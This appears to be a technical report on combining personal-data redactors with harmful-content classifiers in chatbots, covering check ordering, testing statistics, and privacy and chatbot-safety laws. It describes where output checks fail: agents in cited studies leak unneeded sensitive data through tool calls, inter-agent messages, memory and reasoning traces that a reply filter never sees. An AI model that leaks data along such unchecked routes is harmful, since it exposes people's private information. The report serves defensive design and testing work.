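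In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) call the distress that such a cut-off can cause "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They describe a user who felt deeply understood by a chatbot, then isolated and helpless when an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation. Many people could be at risk. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal planning or intent, which would be about a million people a week among ChatGPT's 700 million users in July 2025.

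Ni and Yang propose a gradual transition instead. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. If a safety rule later applied, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, say plainly that a rule limited what it could discuss, and make clear that this was not the user's fault. It would then offer two to four safe choices, such as writing to someone they trust or planning a call to a helpline, and help with the one they chose.

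They present this as a hypothesis, supported by counselling theory and users' accounts, and have not tested it. It also carries a risk, because it keeps a distressed person talking to a chatbot, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. The case against an abrupt refusal is still persuasive, since a short, kind explanation takes the operator almost no effort. All this can be done without showing the user the harmful text. If a reply encourages self-harm, for example, the application should withhold it and offer help instead.

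Operators also need to plan for technical failures. When a guardrail blocks a response, Databricks returns an error such as "Response blocked by output guardrail 'Unsafe content'", which would be a bad message to show someone who had just asked for help. It also blocks the response if the guardrail fails or takes too long, with up to 30 seconds allowed for each call. This policy, known as failing closed, stops violations from getting through during an outage, but it can also block a good reply to someone in crisis.

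The application can reduce both problems by replacing the error with a message that the operator wrote in advance and that includes a helpline number for the user's country. Because the wording is fixed, people can check it beforehand, and the application can send it without passing it through the redactor or the classifier.

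## How should the two checks be combined and tested?

Suppose a customer complains that a neighbour took her delivery, and the grocer's chatbot replies, "Peter Marsh is a pathetic little man. He lives at 14 Elm Road, so go and tell him what everyone thinks of him." The reply leaks Mr Marsh's address and harasses him, so both checks should flag it. The operator can run the two checks in three ways.

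| Arrangement | What the classifier receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Redact, then classify | "{NAME} is a pathetic little man. He lives at {ADDRESS}..." | The classifier may not realise that the target is a real person. |
| Classify, then redact | The original reply | Another system receives Mr Marsh's name and address. |
| Run both at once | The original reply | Another system receives the same data, and the two findings may call for different actions. |

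### Redacting first

The masked reply still contains the insult, so a good classifier might flag it anyway. But a policy may treat insults to a neighbour, a politician and a character in a novel differently, and the classifier can't tell from {NAME} which one was insulted.

PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, uses this order. Kocoń and colleagues describe a detector based on Presidio that scans prompts and replies for names, addresses, phone numbers, e-mail addresses and national identity numbers. It replaces them with placeholders such as [PERSON] or [ORG] before the filters and the repair step run. With these placeholders, the classifier can at least distinguish an insult to a person from an insult to an organisation.

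The advantage is that later stages never receive the data the redactor finds. Anything it misses still reaches them, so the team's claim that this guarantees compliance with European law is too strong. The evaluation gives no separate score for the redactor and doesn't measure how placeholders affect the classifiers. PLLuM's classifier for verbal aggression, the one most relevant to the reply about Mr Marsh, had a recall of only 0.68 on its test set, so it could miss the insult whichever check runs first.

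Numbered placeholders preserve more of the meaning. Yashwant and colleagues use [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2], which would let a classifier distinguish the person a reply insults from the person it thanks. But their scheme gives "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" different numbers, so repeated insults to one man could look like single insults to two. They leave it to future work to study whether placeholders make a language model's output worse.

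### Classifying first

A classifier that reads the original reply can use the name and address as evidence of harassment. If it blocks the reply, the redactor doesn't need to run. A sample in NVIDIA's *guardrails configuration* uses this order for users' messages, listing a general input check before the step that masks sensitive data.

The drawback is that the classifier receives everything the redactor would have removed. This matters little if the classifier runs on the grocer's own computers and keeps no copy, but much more if an outside company runs it, or if it writes out its reasoning and quotes Mr Marsh's address in a log.

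### Running both at once

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that runs its detectors in parallel. Some classify text, for example as self-harm or hate, while another extracts personal data. None receives the others' findings. A separate program, the policy manager, waits for all the results and then decides whether to deliver, mask or block the text.

Running the detectors in parallel saves time. For example, a redactor that took 30 milliseconds and a classifier that took 50 would take 80 milliseconds in sequence but 50 in parallel. In OneShield, the personal-data detector is the slowest, and the others finish while it is still running.

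NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that checks that modify a user's input can produce errors when they run in parallel, because the result then depends on which check finishes first. The same problem could affect the model's replies. A redactor can avoid it by reporting where the personal data is and masking it only after both checks have finished.

The application also needs a rule for conflicting findings. For the reply about Mr Marsh, the application should mask the personal data based on the redactor's finding, while it should block the whole reply based on the classifier's. Blocking has to take priority because the customer would still receive the harassment in a masked reply.

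| Redactor | Classifier | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | Finds no violation | Deliver the reply. |
| Finds personal data | Finds no violation | Mask the data and deliver the rest. |
| Finds nothing | Finds a violation | Block the reply. |
| Finds personal data | Finds a violation | Block the reply. |

The policy manager can also combine findings that would be harmless separately. DeLuca and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows people's names and slightly offensive text, but blocks any sentence that contains both a name and even a little hate. Suppose the operator normally blocks text with a hate score of 0.7 or more, but lowers the threshold to 0.2 when the sentence names someone. The policy manager would then allow an insult about the weather forecast that scored 0.4, but block an insult with the same score that named Mr Marsh.

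This rule makes the classifier's verdict depend on the redactor. If the redactor missed "Marsh", the higher threshold would apply and the insult would reach the customer. The lower threshold would also block more harmless complaints that mention someone by name. *OneShield* gives no error rates for the rule, so an operator using it would have to measure both effects.

Another option is to combine the findings into a single score. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes a system that does this for documents in payment disputes, with a compliance score that covers personal data, content moderation, format and business rules. If an operator simply added such scores together, good formatting could offset a leak of personal data, so each check would need its own minimum score.

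Running both checks at once is usually best when the operator controls both systems. If an outside company runs the classifier, redacting first with labelled, numbered placeholders is safer, although the classifier may then miss some harassment.

### What a check on the visible reply doesn't cover

Even a perfect check on the reply would miss personal data or violations that the chatbot sends by other means. Suppose the customer asks the chatbot to e-mail Mr Marsh, and it sends him an abusive message through the shop's e-mail program. The visible reply might say only "Done, I've sent it", which contains neither personal data nor a violation.

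Amazon Bedrock's filter for personal data has this gap, since it doesn't inspect what a model sends to a tool. According to AWS, it also skips the results that the application returns from the tool, such as a customer's record, and the tool descriptions given to the model. If the model repeats a tool result in its reply, the filter can still catch the data there. Bedrock's traces also keep the values that the filter masked, and if an operator logs model calls, the log keeps the user's original request even if the filter masked or blocked it. AWS recommends a separate masking feature for the logs.

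In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much checking the final output misses. They tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, on 1,000 invented scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, but the task required only three of them. Five models each attempted the scenarios, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which one agent delegated work to the other. This produced 4,979 usable runs.

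| Where an unnecessary field appeared, with two agents | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

In 2,076 runs, or 41.7%, the final output was clean but the messages or memory contained data that the task didn't need. *AgentLeak* describes this as the share of violations that an output-only audit misses, but it is the share of all runs. Among the runs with any leak, the audit would have missed a larger proportion:

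41.7 ÷ 68.9 ≈ 61%

The study uses a strict definition of a leak, which includes a diagnosis that passes unnecessarily from one of a clinic's programs to another, even if no outsider sees it. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so newer ones may have different leak rates. The main finding depends less on the models' age, because an output filter can't mask text it never receives. In a test without attackers, such a filter reduced leaks in the final output from 48% to 1% but left leaks in the internal channels at 31%.

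In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, the agents sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. This is more serious than sending the data to another agent, because it may leave the company.

Operators can put checks on these routes too. NVIDIA lets them inspect documents after retrieval and tool calls before or after they run, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how to enforce the same rules on every tool call at a shared gateway. But masking everything can stop the tools from working. When El Yagoubi and colleagues added masking to the agents' messages and memory in 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the new failures came in tasks where one agent needed data the filter had removed.

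### Personal data in reasoning traces

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An application may show this reasoning trace to the user or store it in a log, so a check that covers only the final answer can miss personal data in the trace.

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, tested six models on 11 types of personal data, with 100 tests for each type. They put an invented detail, such as an e-mail address, into the conversation and then asked for it, either directly or with an instruction to reason step by step. The model was supposed to avoid repeating personal data, and they counted a leak if the detail reappeared in its reasoning or answer.

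On average, the models leaked the detail in 52.3% of the direct tests and 86.3% of the step-by-step tests. Llama 3.3's leak rate for US Social Security numbers rose from 4% to 100%. OpenAI's o3 leaked least, but its average rose from 16.8% to 63.7%.

These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary chatbot's, because every prompt asked for the personal data. The step-by-step prompt also told the model to give its final answer in a fixed format, so the prompts differed in more than the instruction to reason. The study is better evidence that reasoning traces need checking than that they leak in most conversations.

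The team then tried four kinds of detector on the output: pattern rules, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, the entity-recognition model GLiNER2, and a language model acting as a judge. They tried two different judges. To give more weight to serious leaks, they multiplied the F1 for each type of data by 1 for mild types such as names, 3 for medium types such as phone numbers, and 9 for card and Social Security numbers. For example, a detector with an F1 of 0.9 on names, 0.6 on phone numbers and 0.3 on card numbers has an ordinary average of 0.6, but a much lower weighted score:

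(1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 3 + 9) ≈ 0.42

| Detector | Recall | Average F1 | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.414 | 0.472 | 0.632 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.321 | 0.387 | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.841 |
| Judge, o4-mini | 0.492 | 0.597 | 0.682 |
| Judge, Claude Opus | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.741 |

Claude Opus caught the most personal data overall, while GLiNER2 did better on the most sensitive types. The best detector also depended on which model wrote the text. Claude Opus had a weighted score of 0.998 on Llama 3.3's output but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's, where the pattern rules did best with 0.637. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector that works on one model's reasoning will work on another's.

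### A test with four kinds of reply

A good test includes separate replies that contain only leaked personal data, only a policy violation, both, or neither. For each reply, the tester records what the redactor found, what the classifier decided and what the user received.

| Test reply | Redactor should | Classifier should | User should receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Change nothing | Pass it | The original reply |
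| Leak only | Mask the data | Pass it | The masked reply |
| Violation only | Change nothing | Flag it | A fixed message |
| Both | Mask the data | Flag it | A fixed message |

As before, "violation" means a policy violation on grounds other than privacy. If the classifier also has a privacy rule, the tester should record the label from that rule separately. The replies with neither problem should include difficult cases, such as a reply that gives the customer's own address or a factual answer about how investigators detect arson.

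If a test records only whether the user received the right text, it may not show that one of the checks is off. Suppose the test has 1,000 replies, the classifier has been off since the last software update, and the redactor still works well.

| Test reply | Number | Correct result | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| Leak only | 150 | 148 | 99% |
| Violation only | 40 | 0 | 0% |
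| Both | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

Reporting only the total would give the system a 94% pass rate, even though every violation reached the user. If the test had 250 replies of each kind, the same system would pass about 49%, so the overall pass rate depends on the mix of replies as well as on the checks.

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a filter that used only regular expressions. It caught 40 of 60 synthetic prompts with personal data and none of 45 that broke policy. The combined recall of 38% makes the filter look weak at both tasks, although it was moderately good at finding personal data. The paper's own system has a headline recall of 87%, but its recall on the three test sets was 70%, 100% and 68%, so the headline figure is hard to interpret.

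Results for each check should also be broken down by category. In the résumé test by Yashwant and colleagues, the regex-only redactor had high overall recall but missed the name of every reference.

Splitting by language and region matters for similar reasons. *LionGuard 2* (2025) presents a classifier built for Singapore and gives an example in which local slang and acronyms led a chatbot to produce unsafe text. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed the text and LionGuard 2 flagged it. One example chosen by the developer doesn't show how often this happens, but an English test without local slang wouldn't detect the problem. Redactors have a regional weakness too, because a pattern for American phone numbers will miss many foreign ones.

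### Why the test needs ordinary traffic

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of violations than real conversations do, so they make a classifier's flags look more reliable than they are. The operator should therefore run both checks on a random sample of ordinary replies and have people review the flags.

OneShield's self-harm detector had a precision of 96% on its own test set. DeLuca and colleagues also ran it on questions that volunteers had submitted to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. Its precision there was 29.6%, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms. These questions were training examples, not chatbot replies, but the same drop could occur in any product where self-harm is rare.

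To measure recall, the operator needs replies written or collected for the purpose, because a random sample of ordinary traffic may contain no violations. Tests of tool calls and logs can use an invented customer whose record contains a unique phone number. If the number appears in a log or a call to an outside program that doesn't need it, the tester has found a gap.

However, searching for exact copies isn't enough. In the detection tests for *AgentLeak*, searching for planted markers caught 8% of leaks. Adding patterns for known formats raised this to 18%, and adding a language model that could recognise reworded information raised it to 93.4%. A tester would need something similar to notice that "he is being treated for diabetes" reveals a medical code from a patient's record.

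### How many test replies are enough?

A classifier that catches all the violations in a test may still miss some in use. Suppose it really misses 1% of violations. The chance that it catches 300 in a row is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

So a classifier with a 1% failure rate would pass the test perfectly about one time in 20. Testers can turn this around to find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence. If n is the number of independent trials, that rate is:

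p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.00994, or about 1%. A convenient approximation is 3 ÷ n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The calculation applies separately to each group the operator wants to make a claim about. A test with 300 violations spread evenly over ten categories has only 30 in each, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% in any one category. Testing 12 categories in five languages with 300 replies each would take 18,000 replies. Few operators could test that many, so they might use the largest samples for the most serious harms.

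OneShield's self-harm detector missed no cases in the InstructLab questions, for a recall of 100%. Its precision was 29.63%, which would match 8 correct flags out of 27. If there were only eight real cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 31%.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred versions of the same insult with different names are closer to one trial than to 300, because a classifier that catches one will probably catch the rest. Similarly, the 100 reference names that Presidio caught in the résumé test don't support a limit of 3%, because they included only five different names. Even 300 varied replies show only how the check performs on similar material.

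### When to test again

A new model may write in a different style, reason at greater length or violate different rules. Models differed greatly in the study of reasoning traces, which is a good reason to retest the redactor with each new model, even if the redactor itself hasn't changed.

When the **policy changes**, the operator has to review the test labels as well as the classifier. If the grocer started to allow general advice about vitamins, some replies labelled as violations in the old test would no longer be violations, and a classifier that followed the new policy would appear to have got worse when tested against the old labels.

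A **new data source** can introduce kinds of personal data that the redactor has not encountered before. For example, if the grocer connected its chatbot to a pharmacy's records, replies might contain prescription numbers in an unfamiliar format. The operator should add examples of the new data before customers can use the connection.

The checks should also be retested when they change. Yashwant and colleagues recommend measuring both leaks and over-redaction before every change to a redactor's patterns or model. They also suggest falling back to regular expressions if the model that finds names fails to load. This fallback is better than delivering unredacted text, but it leaves names exposed. The test should therefore include a run with the model switched off, to confirm that the fallback works and that the operator receives a warning.

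## Which laws bear on each check?

Laws on personal data and laws on harmful output impose different duties on an operator. Good test results for a redactor may help show that an operator protects its customers' data, but they are not evidence that it has met a duty to respond to suicidal users.

| Law and start date | What the operator must do | Whom it protects | Is a PII redactor enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
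| GDPR (EU), May 2018 | Handle personal data lawfully, accurately and securely, with stricter rules for sensitive types | Living people | No. It helps with security but can't detect false statements. |
| HIPAA Safe Harbor (US), April 2003 | Remove 18 types of identifier before treating health data as de-identified | Patients | For text, possibly, if it finds every type and the remaining facts don't identify anyone |
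| SB 243 (California), January 2026 | Maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users at risk to crisis services | Users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for minors | No |
| Article 47 (New York), November 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and refer those users to crisis services | Users of AI companions | No |
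| Measures on human-like AI (China), July 2026 | Avoid several kinds of harmful content, and intervene when a user's life is at risk | Users of emotional AI services, with extra rules for minors and elderly people | No |
| Ban on intimate imagery without consent (EU), 2 December 2026 | Not supply systems meant to make it, or likely to make it for lack of safeguards, and not use any system to make it | Identifiable people | No |
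| Ban on child sexual abuse material (EU), 2 December 2026 | The same, for this material | Children | No |

### The GDPR has no list of categories

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It gives examples, such as names, identification numbers and location data, but the list is not exhaustive. A person is identifiable if someone could work out who they are, even indirectly.

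A redactor's categories therefore leave out some personal data and include some data that isn't personal. "The dentist across the road" can be personal data even though it contains no name or number. The grocer's helpline number is not personal data, because it belongs to a company, but a redactor that looks for phone numbers would mask it.

Replacing a name doesn't necessarily take text outside the law either. If the grocer changes "Peter Marsh" to [PERSON_1] but keeps a table linking the two, the grocer still holds personal data. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation, which is a safeguard but doesn't make the data anonymous.

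Three of the GDPR's rules are especially relevant to a chatbot's replies:

- **Accuracy.** Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The complaint over ChatGPT's false murder accusation against Arve Hjalmar Holmen relies on this rule. A redactor treats a true sentence and a false one alike.
- **Security.** Articles 5 and 32 require protection against unauthorised disclosure, with measures appropriate to the risk. A well-tested redactor is useful evidence here, but the duty also covers the logs and tool calls that a check on the visible reply never reaches.
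- **Special categories.** Article 9 generally forbids the processing of data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has no category for religion or health.

A name can reveal special-category data. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of a person's partner could count as processing data about that person's sexual orientation. A redactor would label the partner's name as an ordinary name.

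A response classifier can also create sensitive data. If the grocer records that a named customer's conversation scored 0.9 for self-harm, the score is probably data about her health. The grocer would then need an exception under Article 9 to keep the score, even if it ran the classifier only to protect her.

### The 18 HIPAA identifiers

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle data for them. It would normally cover a pharmacy but not a grocer that only sells vitamins. Its Safe Harbor method names 18 types of identifier that an organisation must remove before it can treat health information as de-identified, so it is closer to a redactor's list than the GDPR is. The table compares these 18 types with Privacy Filter's eight categories.

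| Safe Harbor identifiers | Closest Privacy Filter category |
|---|---|
| Names | Names |
| Places smaller than a state | Addresses |
| Dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89 | Dates, but not ages |
| Telephone numbers; fax numbers | Phone numbers |
| E-mail addresses | E-mail addresses |
| Web addresses | Web addresses |
| Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers | Account numbers |
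| Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; IP addresses | No dedicated category |
| Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers; full-face photographs | None, because it reads only text |
| Any other unique number, characteristic or code | No general category |

A redactor and Safe Harbor can cover the same categories of data but remove different details. An invented note might read, "A 93-year-old from ZIP code 38103 entered hospital on 4 March 2026 with diabetes." Under Safe Harbor, it could become "A patient aged 90 or over from ZIP area 381 entered hospital in 2026 with diabetes." The first three digits of the ZIP code may stay because more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. An ordinary redactor would probably mask the whole date and ZIP code but leave the age.

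Safe Harbor also leaves the diagnosis in place, because it removes only the link between a person and the medical facts. But the GDPR treats the diagnosis itself as sensitive for as long as anyone can connect it to the patient.

Safe Harbor also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. In the résumé test by Yashwant and colleagues, the redactors deliberately kept the city of Memphis and the employer's name. Safe Harbor would have required removing both if the text had been a medical record.

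Removing all 18 types is not enough if the organisation actually knows that the remaining information could identify the patient, and a redactor can't check what a hospital's staff know. Safe Harbor also doesn't apply to every reply a chatbot gives. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot may tell a patient about her own prescription.

### Suicide and self-harm in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions.

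An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol.

A response classifier can therefore help with only part of the duty. It can help to prevent harmful replies, but whether the operator must make a referral depends on what the user says. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that she doesn't want to live any more, and it replies with a suggestion for supper. A classifier that judges only whether the reply encourages self-harm might pass it, but the operator would still have to make the referral.

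SB 243 also leaves unclear how far a chatbot may go in supporting a user who mentions suicide. The law doesn't define "self-harm content", and another provision refers to protocols that prohibit a response "about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, this wording could cover a supportive conversation as well as a dangerous one. It can't sensibly bar every mention of suicide, because the law requires a referral to a suicide hotline or similar service. An operator still has to decide how much more the chatbot may say, and a cautious lawyer might recommend the kind of abrupt refusal that Ni and Yang warn against.

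If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses. When the system detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. The section does not separately require screening the model's replies for harmful content. An operator that checks only the replies could therefore break the law, even with an excellent classifier.

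The two states also define companions differently. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never asks such questions would probably fall outside New York's definition, but it might fall within California's if it could meet a user's social needs.

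New York defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without an intent to die. It is unclear whether this includes a user who says she has stopped eating to lose weight. SB 243 doesn't define the term. An operator that wants to protect people with eating disorders should therefore name those disorders in its own policy.

Both laws exclude bots used only for customer service, so they normally wouldn't cover the grocer's chatbot, even if it encouraged a customer to starve herself. The chatbot could lose the exclusion if the grocer turned it into a friendly companion that remembered customers and asked how they felt. The exclusion also doesn't protect the grocer from other claims. For example, the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* sued before either companion law took effect.

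A redactor has a small role in California. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and which protocols they use, and the reports must not include users' personal information. Redaction could help remove it, but a report with only totals and a description of protocols would need no redaction.

### China's rules on emotional AI services

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April as Order No. 21, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They cover services to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

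Accounts differ on whether the measures cover customer service. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) includes it among the uses of human-like AI, but Just Security and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) both report that ordinary customer service is exempt. The exemption fits the definition, since a bot that only tracks deliveries offers no continuing emotional interaction.

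The list of prohibited content is much longer than in either American law. It includes political content, such as incitement to subvert the state, as well as obscenity, defamation and ethnic hatred. Providers must not generate verbal abuse that damages a user's dignity and mental health, or content that encourages, glorifies or implies self-harm or suicide. They must also avoid fostering emotional dependency, which could require looking for patterns across many conversations. Latham & Watkins point out that providers will in practice need measures such as output filtering.

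One privacy rule prohibits providers from generating content that induces users to reveal personal information. A redactor would miss a companion chatbot's question "Where do you live, and when are you home alone?" because it contains no personal data. A classifier with a written policy could flag it.

The measures also require the provider to generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help if the user shows extreme emotions. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as an intention to commit suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The provider therefore can't anonymise everything at the start, because it has to be able to link the conversation to a real person.

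Other provisions require providers to protect the conversations with measures such as encryption, and generally bar them from sharing the conversations with third parties without the user's explicit consent. This could affect the choice of response classifier, because sending every conversation to an outside company for checking may count as sharing. Providers also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in the conversations. Redaction could help remove this information from training data if the redactor recognised it.

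### Intimate imagery of a real person

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two bans to the EU's AI Act, both of which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

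A company breaks the rules if it supplies a system intended to make such material. It can also break them with a general-purpose system if two conditions are met:

1. The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse.

An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the rules only if it uses the system in order to make the material. The introduction to the regulation says this excludes accidental generation.

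The introduction lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, output controls, and content classification and filtering. A response classifier for images could therefore be part of a company's defence. The company would need test results to support that defence, because adequate safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. Testing also needs legal advice, because the rules on child sexual abuse material allow red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) only where national law provides a defence.

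Intimate imagery of a real person falls under both kinds of law. It is harmful content and also personal data, because it shows an identifiable person. The result depends on whom the output depicts and what that person agreed to.

| Output | EU ban on intimate imagery | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic intimate image of a real adult who has not consented | Applies | Applies |
| The same image, with the adult's explicit consent to its creation | Does not apply | Still applies, including to who may receive the image |
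| Realistic intimate image of an invented adult who resembles no real person | Does not apply | Normally does not apply |
| Sexual text about a named adult | Probably does not apply | Applies |

Neither check can settle these cases alone. A text redactor could remove the person's name from a caption, but the face would remain. An image classifier could detect nudity but not consent, so the operator would need a reliable record that the person had consented. The European Union's regulation requires systems intended for such imagery to collect and demonstrate consent in compliance with the GDPR. The consent record is also personal data and may be almost as sensitive as the image.

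The ban on child sexual abuse material doesn't depend on consent or on whether the child is identifiable. According to the regulation's introduction, the ban includes wholly synthetic material, so hiding a child's identity would not make an image lawful.

### Who enforces each law?

A faulty reply can lead to action by different authorities, or by none. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine breaches of its basic principles up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Holmen complaint is still pending, so it has not settled what the GDPR's accuracy rule requires of a chatbot. In the United States, the federal health department enforces HIPAA.

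Under the California Legislature's text, injured people can sue for a court order, legal costs, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. An operator whose detection system was off for 30 days could therefore face a penalty of up to $450,000, even if no user was harmed.

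China's fines are small by comparison. The highest is RMB 200,000, about $30,000, for violations that endanger life and health and have harmful consequences. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which could cost a large company far more.

The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for violating either of the two new EU bans, with lower limits for small companies. The EU's AI Office handles cases where one corporate group developed both the model and the product built on it, and national authorities handle most others. A data protection authority could separately investigate the same image under the GDPR.
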